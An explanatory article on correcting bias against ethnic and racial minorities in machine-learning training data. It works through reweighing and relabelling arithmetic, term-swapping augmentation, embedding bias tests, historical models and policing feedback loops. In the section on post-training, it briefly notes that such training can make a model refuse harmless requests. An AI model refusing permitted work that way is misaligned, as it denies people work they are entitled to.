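# Correcting Bias Against Minorities in Training Data, and What the Corrected Model No Longer Shows

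## What a corrected dataset changes in a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, employers use them to sort job applicants, and chatbots and image generators are models too. The examples are usually records of what people have done, written or photographed. Where people have discriminated against an ethnic or racial minority, the records show the results, and a model trained on them tends to repeat the discrimination.

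*Dataset correction* means deliberately changing training data before training begins, by removing, adding, reweighting or relabelling examples, to reduce a model's bias against a group. Training on the changed data produces a *corrected model*, and training the same model without the change produces an *uncorrected model*. A corrected model describes a world in which the discrimination is weaker than it really is, or missing. Some writers want models to describe the world as it is, some want them to stop passing injustice on, and others think either choice has moral drawbacks. The corrections they disagree about involve only a handful of operations on data, most of them simple enough to work through by hand.

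### How a model picks up group patterns

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Each training example pairs a list of features, written x, with a label, written y. For a loan applicant the features might be income, credit history and family status, and the label is 1 if the bank approved the loan and 0 if it did not. Training is a search for a function f whose outputs come as close as possible to the labels. The most common measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors over all the examples:

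L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Any pattern that brings this sum down is useful to the search, whether or not the pattern is fair.

A made-up employer had 100 past applicants, 50 from the majority and 50 from a minority, and hired 30 of the majority applicants and 10 of the minority applicants. A model is trained to minimize squared error on these decisions, coded as 1 for hired and 0 for rejected. If it sees only an applicant's group, it learns each group's average, so it outputs 0.6 for a majority applicant and 0.2 for a minority applicant, which reproduces the employer's 40-point gap exactly. If the employer now uses a cutoff of 0.5 to decide whom to interview, every majority applicant gets an interview and no minority applicant does, so the cutoff turns a partial disadvantage in the records into a total one.

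Deleting the column that records the group often fails to correct the bias, because other features act as proxies for the group. Hellström and colleagues mention area code and hairstyle as possible proxies for race. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured the effect of deleting the column. In one test they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to separate more violent from less violent communities in the United States, which they also divided by the size of their Black population. The tree's predictions for communities with larger and smaller Black populations differed by 40.14 percentage points when the data included that division and by 38.07 when it didn't. On Dutch census data, deleting the sex column cut the gap between the sexes from 34.91 points to 17.92, so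 the effect depends heavily on the other columns in the data.

Language models learn by predicting words from the words around them, so they pick up group patterns from which words appear together, and there is no single column to delete. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) discuss word embeddings, an older kind of language model that positions words relative to one another based on how people use them. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that one set of embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". That finding is about gender, as is much of the research on text, but the same mechanism applies to any group that people write about in recurring ways.

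### Where the patterns come from

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data" covers too many different faults to be a useful diagnosis. They sort the faults by where each one enters the machine learning process.

*Historical bias* remains even in perfectly sampled and measured data because the world was unjust. For example, in 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the world and could still reinforce a stereotype.

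*Representation bias* arises when some groups are missing from the data or too rare in it. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Sampling groups in proportion to their share of the population does not prevent this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still gives the model few examples to learn from.

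*Label bias* occurs when recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag classify it as a type of measurement bias. For example, developers of crime-prediction systems use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but police often patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same amount of crime there can produce more arrests.

Which remedy might work depends on whether the data has too few examples of a group or measures the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women, and the detector improves because its data had too few of them. A colleague whose model rates women as less suitable job candidates copies her and collects more records of women. This doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings come from the same assessors.

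It can be hard to tell from a dataset alone which fault it has. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that unrepresentative sampling can create correlations between a sensitive trait and an outcome that look much like the traces of historical injustice. Whether the labels are biased also depends on the model's purpose. The made-up employer's file is an accurate record of whom the employer hired, but the same entries may contain label bias if a developer uses them as a record of who could do the job.

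### Two ways for a model to be right

Deery and Bailey distinguish two standards for a model. A model has *descriptive accuracy* to the degree that it, or its output, matches the world or people's use of language as it is. It has *normative correctness* to the degree that it matches the world as it ought to be, on some stated moral view. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 are descriptively accurate about the employer's past hiring. Scores of 0.4 and 0.4 are normatively correct if one thinks that both groups should have the same hiring rate.

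The moral view needs stating because someone might instead hold that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. On that view, nobody can say which scores would be right here, because the file has no column for qualifications. Kamiran and Calders count any difference in rates between groups as discrimination, but they concede that this is sometimes too strict. For example, they find it acceptable for a car insurer that selects customers by their past accidents to turn away more men than women if more men have had several accidents.

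A model can also be descriptively accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. Deery and Bailey point out that the "homemaker" embedding accurately reflects how people use the word "woman" but misrepresents what the word means.

Correcting a dataset often makes a model both fairer and more accurate. Adding pictures of Indian weddings to ImageNet makes a classifier fairer to Indian users and better at recognising weddings, and replacing a false label with a true one also helps on both counts. The two standards conflict over historical bias, where the data accurately reflect an unjust society. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, compares AI to a mirror: a globally representative dataset removes the mirror's distortion, and society's injustices then show more clearly. A developer who doesn't want the model to reproduce those injustices has to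 alter accurate data.

### Removing and rewriting text

The simplest correction is to remove examples. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to do this for text. It first finds sentences that name a group. A language model then picks out those that may express a stereotype, a scoring step rates how strongly each one is worded, and the system removes the sentences that score above a threshold. It removed 1,705 sentences when run for religion on a collection called Small Heap. The remaining text contains fewer slurs against a faith, but it also gives a model trained on it less evidence that people write them.

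Removal does little to even out how often each group is mentioned. Small Heap contained 16,725 words naming Christians or Christianity, 5,416 for Islam, 4,227 for Judaism, 724 for Hinduism and 377 for Buddhism. Developers use counterfactual data augmentation to even out such counts and weaken the associations between groups and topics. They copy each sentence that names a group, replace the group term with another, and add the copy to the data. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which is copied as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Both sentences then appear equally often in the training data, so the word "kitchen" no longer predicts the cleaner's sex.

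*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to race and ethnicity, using US Census categories. Its program picks a word that names or implies a group and picks a different group at random. A second model then rewrites the passage for the new group so that names and pronouns still agree. For example, a "black Austin Powers" becomes an "Asian Austin Powers". The rewritten passage replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size. The rewriting model was trained on 98,583 passages that people had altered.

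They then trained a language model from scratch on rewritten text and compared it with one trained on ordinary text. On one test suite, the share of comparisons that showed gender bias fell from 36.1% to 19.9%, and the share that showed racial bias fell from 27.3% to 23.8%. With ten times as much training text, the share for race fell only from 28.4% to 27.6%, and the corrected model did worse on another test of racial stereotypes. General language ability hardly changed. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) also reports smaller gains for race than for gender. A likely reason is that English marks gender in its pronouns, while ethnicity shows mostly in names and a few adjectives, so a program has fewer words to swap.

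Swapping can introduce factual errors. Qian and colleagues' program turned Queen Victoria into a King Victor who never reigned. Cruder word-swapping yields sentences such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). Similarly, if a program that swaps racial terms were given the sentence "the bank refused to lend to Black families in this district", it would write that the bank refused to lend to white families. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens every association between a group and anything else, including harmless ones, because deciding which are harmful is often subjective. They suggest more selective methods as future work.

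Checking that each rewritten sentence makes sense reduces the damage, but it can also remove most of the correction. Görge and colleagues measured how far their data was from equal shares for the five religions, with a score of 0 meaning equal. Small Heap began at 0.41. Plain swapping altered 6,124 sentences and lowered the score to 0.22. When the system kept only swaps that were grammatical and plausible in context, it altered 1,216 sentences and the score fell only to 0.38.

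Equal shares were a choice, since no country has equal numbers of Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews and Muslims. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study of image collections, found that people who build datasets also differ on this, with some trying to keep natural proportions and others aiming for rough balance. Measuring imbalance does not determine which approach is right.

### Relabelling and reweighing records

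Records in a table, such as loan or hiring files, allow more exact corrections. Kamiran and Calders worked out several. One is relabelling, which they call "massaging": change some minority rejections to acceptances and an equal number of majority acceptances to rejections. The number of swaps needed to close the gap is

M = gap × (minority applicants × majority applicants) / all applicants

For the made-up employer this is 0.4 × (50 × 50) / 100 = 10. Ten rejected minority applicants become "hired" and ten hired majority applicants become "rejected", which leaves each group with 20 hires out of 50. Kamiran and Calders choose which twenty labels to change by training a model to rank the applicants and flipping the borderline cases. Even so, a fifth of the records no longer match what the employer did. The method in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues,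 2017) limits such damage by controlling, among other things, how much individual records are distorted.

Reweighing leaves every label as it was and changes how much each record counts in training:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of applicants we would expect to have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Half the employer's applicants belong to the minority and 40% of all applicants were hired, so we would expect hired minority applicants to make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all applicants. They actually make up 10%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

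| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, hired | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Majority, rejected | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Minority, hired | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |
| Minority, rejected | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Training now multiplies each applicant's squared error by the weight. In the weighted file, both groups have 20 hires out of 50, so a model whose only input is the group outputs 0.4 for everyone. It no longer learns the recorded gap of 40 percentage points. For learning methods that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, duplicating some records and dropping others until the four counts are 20, 30, 20 and 30.

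The correction stops minority membership from lowering an applicant's score. The overall hiring rate is still 40%, and no record contains a false outcome. But the model no longer shows that this employer hired majority applicants at three times the rate of minority applicants. Anyone who inferred past hiring from the corrected model would conclude that the employer had treated both groups alike. The difference between what a corrected model shows and what one can measure in the world is its *skew*, and here the skew in the hiring gap is the full 40 percentage points. Reweighing leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, so an investigator with the file can still calculate the hiring rates of 60% and 20%. After relabelling, the investigator would need a copy of the original file.

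Closing the gap also lowers accuracy. Kamiran and Calders proved that, for a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes perfectly, the loss is proportional to the gap closed. If the overall acceptance rate stays fixed, each point of gap closed lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (minority share) × (majority share) points. With two groups of equal size that is half a point, so closing the employer's gap lowers accuracy by at least 20 points. With a minority of 10%, the minimum loss would be about 7 points.

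"Accuracy" in this theorem means agreement with the records, and Kamiran and Calders admit that requiring it is debatable when the records come from a biased process. The loss of accuracy can also be much smaller in practice, because real models make many uncertain predictions, and changing the least certain ones lowers accuracy only slightly. On American census data, resampling cut the gap between men and women in a decision tree's predictions of high income from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

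These methods guarantee balance in the training data, but a model trained on balanced data can still produce unbalanced predictions, as the remaining gap of 3.32 points shows. The connection between balanced data and balanced predictions is even weaker for language models. Görge and colleagues took three models already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on text corrected for gender. Earlier studies had often compared such a model only with its state before the extra training. Görge and colleagues also compared it with the same model given similar extra training on uncorrected text, and much of the apparent benefit disappeared. On one benchmark, where 0 is ideal, the largest model's bias score went from −4.75 to −1.41 after training on gender-swapped text, and to −1.16 after training on uncorrected text.

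The correction did have a measurable effect in a test with sentences about occupations. The largest model showed almost no gender bias about stereotypically male jobs, but it associated stereotypically female jobs with women more strongly than the uncorrected model did. The correction system had added women to sentences about men but never men to sentences about women. Görge and colleagues also suspect that 18.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of corrected text were too few to outweigh what the models had already learned.

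### Changes made after the data

Developers can also leave the training data unchanged and correct for bias at a later stage. Much of the evidence in the dispute over corrected models comes from finished products, which combine the effects of several kinds of change. If a chatbot avoids the subject of racial discrimination, the cause may be filtered training text, but it may just as easily be a change made later.

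*Post-training* is the later training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with that second model. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) groups this with swapping group terms, since both alter what a model learns. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates them, which is more useful for questions of descriptive accuracy. Post-training examples show how an assistant should answer, but they do not change the hiring files or news reports from which the model first learned about the world. A model may still hold a pattern that it has learned not to express. Post-training can also make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless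 requests, and such refusals are not evidence that anyone corrected the dataset.

Hidden prompt rewriting changes the user's request and leaves the model unchanged. The company that runs an image generator adds words to the request before the model receives it, so that "a doctor" becomes, for example, "a doctor, of varied ethnicity". The user sees varied pictures and may attribute the balance to the model, though it would disappear if the model received the original request.

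The last stage is output filtering, in which software blocks, replaces or chooses among the model's answers. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* takes this general approach, steering the text as the model produces it, which works even for a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, conclude that the general effectiveness of corrections to data, models and outputs remains uncertain.

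Deery and Bailey describe a case, again about gender, in which a late change did not remove the learned pattern. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and Google Translate used to translate "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor". In 2018 Google began offering both versions. But when Deery and Bailey entered two Turkish sentences, one asking about John's brother and the other saying he was a nurse, Google Translate returned "Did you meet John's brother? She is a nurse."

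## The case for models that describe the world as it is

Some researchers think models should generally record how people speak and act, including their prejudices, and that developers should deal with those prejudices afterwards, in the products that use the models. Google worked this way when it began offering two translations of a Turkish sentence, which changed what users saw but left most of what its model had learned unchanged.

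The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made this case in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). He was replying to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argued that text collected from the web overrepresents dominant views, including white supremacist ones, and that models trained on it harm marginalized people. The paper urged developers to choose and document their data carefully instead of collecting as much as possible. Goldberg endorsed most of this, but objected that the paper took for granted that a model should match "the world as we believe it should be". He considered it an open question whether a model should do that or match its data unchanged. Groups disagree about how the world should be, and he judged the beliefs in this paper to be North American and left-leaning.

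Goldberg's main example is slurs. They are part of language, so a model trained without them does not model language as people use it, and it can't flag slurs in people's writing. Scholars who study a society through the texts it left behind need that society's prejudices in the model, and so do people who study political speech. Novelists and rappers use offensive words as literary devices, and a model that writes fiction may need them too. Goldberg accepts that slurs are out of place in many products, perhaps most. He would handle this separately in each application, partly because deciding which words and patterns are unacceptable is political. He wrote that people should at least acknowledge that there could be two valid kinds of language model, for different uses.

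Goldberg may have overstated the disagreement. A commenter objected that Bender and colleagues never proposed the remedies he attacks. The day after publication, Goldberg added a note saying that anyone who reads their paper as a list of risks to weigh probably agrees with him already. Bender and colleagues themselves criticize crude filtering. The developers of one large collection of web text removed every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Bender and colleagues warn that such filters can also remove pages where members of a minority reclaim a slur or describe themselves positively.

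In *Language necessarily contains human biases* (Princeton CITP, 2016), Arvind Narayanan wrote that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing a model of language "necessarily harms meaning". He argued that a learning program has no good way to tell a prejudice from a fact or a harmless association, because it learns all of them from the same word statistics. He proposed leaving the model's representation of language unchanged and building a separate component to control how a system acts on it, much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases.

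Hal Daumé III, who studies language and computing, asked in a comment why "male" should count as part of the meaning of "doctor". Joanna Bryson, who worked with Narayanan on the underlying research, answered that a word's meaning is just the expectations people have about its use. If so, any correction that weakens an association changes meaning by definition. Deery and Bailey, who separate how people use "woman" from what the word means, would reject Bryson's definition. If Narayanan is predicting that correction damages a model's command of language, the prediction looks too strong, because the model that Qian and colleagues trained on rewritten text kept nearly all of its general ability.

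### Unwelcome results and treated symptoms

A popular version of the view does not draw on linguistics. Miessler (2017), in *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable*, argues that an algorithm is biased only if it fails to represent reality. He imagines an analysis showing that Asian women seldom choose Black men as dates, and a program that recommends skin whitener to a woman in Shanghai because many women like her want it. He thinks companies may suppress such results but shouldn't pretend to be repairing a broken algorithm.

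That is reasonable advice about labels, since a sampling error and an unpleasant fact need different remedies. But Miessler's definition of bias leaves out the effects of acting on a prediction. An accurate forecast that a woman will buy skin whitener does not settle whether to advertise it to her. And if a dating site stopped showing Black men to Asian women because of past choices, it would make those choices harder to change.

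Camilla Bertoncin reaches a similar position out of concern about inequality. In *To Debias or Not to Debias?*, written for the British innovation foundation Nesta, she argues that removing sensitive information from data distorts a program's representation of the world and treats only a symptom, because inequality in society drives discrimination. She finds it "curious to address social inequality by telling our algorithm that it doesn't exist". Her example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She credits it with exposing how unequally the police treat African Americans. But she doubts that anyone should use such a tool to decide a person's future, and she would rather people argued about its uses than about its data.

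Treating a symptom can still be worthwhile. When a bank stops penalising minority applicants, some of them get loans they would otherwise have been refused, even though the wider inequality remains. Bertoncin is also mainly criticising one of the crudest corrections, deleting a column. In Kamiran and Calders's test on American communities, that left nearly all of the gap in place.

### Measuring prejudice with word embeddings

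If a model absorbs the prejudice in its training text, a researcher can measure that prejudice by examining the model. The best-known demonstrations used word embeddings, which are now outdated. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, typically about 300.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which adapts a psychological test to embeddings. The Implicit Association Test times people while they pair concepts. If they are quicker to pair white names with pleasant words than to pair Black names with pleasant words, psychologists take this as evidence of an implicit association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They gave each name w a score:

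s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

They then compared the two groups of names:

d = (average s of white names − average s of Black names) / standard deviation of s over all names

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. If the white names average 0.10, the Black names average 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.05, then d = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.05 = 1.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, and d can be at most 2 here.

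Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. With 32 European American and 32 African American names, d was 1.41, compared with 1.50 for flowers against insects. They also tried names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, the white names were again closer to pleasant words, with d at 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. This fits the idea that implicit associations influence employers, but it doesn't show that they caused these employers' decisions.

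The embedding contained facts as well as prejudices. Across 50 occupations, how close an occupation's name was to words for women correlated at 0.90 with the share of its American workers who were women. The study has no equivalent result for race.

In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the same three researchers imagine a simple program that uses such an embedding to rate film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. The program would give a review a lower score if an actor's European American name were replaced with an African American one. They conclude that developers can't entirely remove prejudice from such a system and must compensate for it.

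Caliskan and colleagues suggested that their test might also reveal the associations of people who can no longer be tested. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, did something similar with their own measure, using embeddings trained separately on American texts from each decade of the twentieth century. They represented each ethnic group by averaging the number lists of 20 surnames typical of that group, then measured whether an adjective was closer to the Asian average or the white average.

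In 1910 the ten adjectives tied most strongly to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". In 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The adjectives as a whole shifted most sharply in the 1960s, when a new law led to much more Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s. The association between Asian surnames and words used for outsiders weakened more steadily. The adjectives tied to Russian surnames shifted most in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War.

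Garg and colleagues also trained embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words for Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the association grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A developer who had evened out the articles' descriptions of the two religions would have erased this finding.

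Psychologists have also used embeddings to test theories. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues examined how 600 billion words and word pieces of online text portray 20 social groups, including Muslims and Christians. According to one theory of stereotypes, people who see a group as warm don't tend to see it as competent. But in the embeddings, groups portrayed as warmer also tended to be portrayed as more competent.

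### What embeddings measure

Even when nobody has corrected the training data, a word embedding can reflect stereotypes about jobs more closely than it reflects who does them. Garg and colleagues compared their embeddings with census records and found that the scores for Hispanic and Asian surnames predicted each group's share of an occupation. For gender, they also had ratings of how stereotypically male or female people consider each job. When they entered both the ratings and women's actual share of each job into one statistical model, only the ratings still helped to explain the embedding's scores. Such an embedding is useful to a historian of prejudice, but it would give someone who wants to know who does which job an answer distorted toward the stereotype.

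The method has other limits. Garg and colleagues had to leave out Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. They also caution that what people published in 1910 may not match what most people thought then.

Caliskan and colleagues' test is easy to misread because, as *ML-EAT* (2024) points out, d only compares two groups. In the made-up example above, both averages are positive, so both sets of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Someone who knew only that d was 1.2 might think that the Black names had unpleasant associations. *ML-EAT* found that both sets of names were also closer to pleasant words in the original results for the names of young and old people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. Such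 tests are probably safer for comparing two bodies of text than for measuring how prejudiced either one is.

### Language models trained on old text

Embeddings only give associations between words. More recently, researchers have trained whole language models on historical text without removing its prejudices. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914, for about $1,440 in computing. It wrote less coherently than a modern commercial model but matched the period's style much better. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a similar project for Classical Chinese.

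*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) provides direct evidence about an ethnic minority, from models trained on pre-1918 Polish text. When the researchers gave two of the models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 for foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 for the whole province. The researchers argue that suppressing such output would make the models less valuable for historical research.

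The output is evidence of how people wrote about Jews, but not of how many Jews lived in Galicia. It is also weak evidence of how common such writing was, because the prompt named the topic. When the researchers used a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject. They also ran a set of neutral prompts and recorded how often the model named an ethnic group, which comes closer to a measurement. A historian would still want to check the result against the original newspapers.

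*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) acknowledges that such a model is partial. Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.68% of the model's training text, and the researchers say it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". They plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future public releases. Goldberg proposed roughly the same arrangement, in which the prejudice stays in the training data and restrictions are added for the public.

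### Forecasting a biased bank

People also need to forecast what biased institutions will do. Hellström and colleagues give the example of a bank with a history of biased lending. A model that predicts whether this bank will approve an application should reproduce the bias, because the bias affects the bank's decision. The same bias would be a fault in a model that helps the bank decide whom to approve.

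Suppose the bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants with the same income and credit history, and receives equal numbers from each group. A model trained on the bank's records learns both rates. If a developer first reweighs the records so that the groups have equal approval rates, the corrected model gives everyone a 45% chance. A housing adviser who relied on it would expect the bank to approve 45 of 100 minority clients, but the bank would approve 30. With the uncorrected model, the adviser would have known to send some of those clients to another lender. A regulator could also enter the same application into the uncorrected model twice, changing only the applicant's group, and see the 30-point gap, which the corrected model would not show.

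But if the bank used the uncorrected model to make decisions, it would impose the same 30-point gap on its next applicants. The model suits the adviser and the regulator because they use it to learn about the bank and can act against the bias it reveals.

Some common fairness tests would miss the problem. Hellström and colleagues point out that most statistical measures of bias treat the recorded decisions as the correct answers. A model that copied all the bank's decisions would make no errors for either group, so it would pass a test that requires equal error rates while being as biased as the bank.

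The argument from prediction applies only if there are records of the decisions someone wants to forecast and the bank keeps making those decisions the same way. It holds even if the bank was wrong about who would repay. Whether a rejection is also good evidence about the applicant is a separate question about errors in the data.

### Whose world the data describe

Anna Rogers, who studies language and computing, calls Goldberg's argument "completely valid" in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021). She agrees that researchers should not alter a representative sample of whatever they are studying, and that a study of social bias should keep racist comments in its data. But she adds that a sample represents only the people it came from.

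GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey that found 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Rogers writes that the pages are a good sample for studying the worldview of Reddit users, but that Reddit users do not represent the general population. Similarly, she writes that nobody should build a collection of "British English" from Londoners alone.

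Collecting more data does not solve this. One reviewer suggested to Rogers that training sets had become so large that they were no longer samples. She replied that anything short of all human speech and writing is a sample, and not a representative one, because people have unequal access to technology and much of what they say stays on closed platforms such as Facebook. Developers then filter what they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI selected web pages that resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to, and Bender and colleagues note that nobody measured what else the filter removed. Rogers concludes that using whatever data is convenient is also curation. Developers who do not change their data to reduce bias still make many other choices about what goes into it.

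A commenter called Madame Pratolungo accused Goldberg of treating text from the internet as if it were the world. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, she wrote, although there are about two billion Muslims and the great majority are not violent. She could see why an anthropologist studying Reddit or a screenwriter imitating its users might want such a model, but not why anyone else would.

Goldberg answered that he had never claimed the data reflected the world. Text from Reddit shows how people use language on Reddit, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to model. He also conceded that current language models probably don't represent even their own training text accurately, because they tend to exaggerate common patterns and underrepresent rare ones. He thinks developers should fix this. Until they do, a historian can't assume that the prejudice in a model's output is as strong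 as the prejudice in the texts it was trained on.

The defensible view is therefore narrower than Miessler's. Researchers have good reason to leave the data alone when they know where a text came from and want to study the people who wrote it, as does anyone who wants to forecast an institution's decisions from its records. Rogers accepts the first use, and the bank example supports the second. But a model can accurately reproduce what its sources wrote about a minority and still be wrong about the minority, as GPT-3 was about Muslims.

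The view also does not settle how to build a product for the public. Rogers notes that most questions people ask in daily life are about things like the time and the weather, so even a perfectly representative sample of them would be poor training data for a system that answers questions. A developer may also want a system to be less racist than the text it learned from. Goldberg would do this by filtering the output. Rogers thinks filtering might work as well as changing the data, or better, and that only experiments can tell. Developers who choose filtering would still need examples of racist text to build and test the filter, so they would have to keep some of the material that correcting the data would remove.

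## The case for correcting data that record injustice

If a bank's past lending decisions were biased, a model that predicts them accurately will repeat the bias when the bank uses it to make new ones. Each rejection of a qualified minority applicant is then a new act of discrimination, even if nobody now at the bank is prejudiced. Supporters of correcting the data think preventing this matters more than preserving the old pattern in the model. The bank can archive the original records for anyone who wants to study them.

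Xiang applies the distinction between prediction and decision to the courts. A forecast of whether the police will rearrest a defendant has to reflect biased policing, but a judge deciding whom to detain needs a model that separates crime from over-policing. Xiang thinks many of the harms of AI come from confusing these tasks. She also objects to the idea that correction adds errors to accurate data. She argues that every model is an approximation full of errors, and that developers who correct for bias are fixing existing errors in the direction that equity favours.

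That reply works when the data mismeasure something, as arrests mismeasure crime, but not when the bias is historical. Correcting historical bias means giving up some descriptive accuracy, so the developer needs a moral reason to do it.

### How a model can widen a gap

A model trained on one person's prejudiced decisions can harm far more people than that person could. A prejudiced hiring manager harms applicants to one firm, but if twenty firms buy software trained on that manager's decisions, all twenty may reject an applicant whom the manager would have rejected. Xiang makes a similar argument about generated pictures, using an example about gender. If an image generator shows men whenever someone asks for a "CEO", and artists and filmmakers use or imitate those pictures, the stereotype spreads further. She does not measure how far it spreads.

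A model's outputs can also shape its later training data. With a cutoff of 0.5, the made-up employer interviews only majority applicants. Suppose that 50 people from each group apply the next year and the employer again hires 40, all from the majority. Including the 30 majority and 10 minority applicants it hired before, it has now hired 70 of 100 majority applicants and 10 of 100 minority applicants. A model trained on both years gives the groups scores of 0.7 and 0.1, so the gap has grown from 40 points to 60 even though nobody became more prejudiced. Because no minority applicant got an interview, the new records contain no minority successes that could correct the model.

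The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that the hiring tools Amazon and other companies trained on past data produce more biased data for their own retraining, in a "runaway feedback loop".

### Patrols and crime records

Researchers have studied these loops most closely in policing, because officers find crime only where they look for it. In a simple example, a northern and a southern district have equal amounts of crime. Police used to patrol the north more, so they have recorded 60 crimes there and 40 in the south. Each week the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records 10 crimes wherever it goes.

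| Weeks | Crimes recorded in the north | Crimes recorded in the south | Share from the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 52 | 580 | 40 | 94% |
| 260 | 2,660 | 40 | 99% |

The patrol never visits the south, so the north's share of recorded crime drifts towards 100%. Every entry in the file is true, since the police did find those crimes. But a model trained on the file would predict that nearly all crime happens in the north.

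The result depends on how the department chooses where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a gentler rule, which sends patrols to each district in proportion to its recorded crime. The paper models this as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. The officer visits the district whose colour is drawn at random, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

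If crime is equal in both districts and the urn starts with 60 northern and 40 southern balls, the northern share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(60, 40), rather than climbing to 100%. That value averages 60% and falls between 50% and 70% about 19 times out of 20. The department may patrol for decades without learning that the districts have equal crime. But if crime differs even slightly, so that officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends practically every patrol to the district with 11%.

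Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already reported a loop of this kind in 2016. They simulated police in Oakland, California, using PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, to look for drug crime. They gave the program Oakland's crime records and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, which the *Oxford Handbook* chapter describes as predominantly Black.

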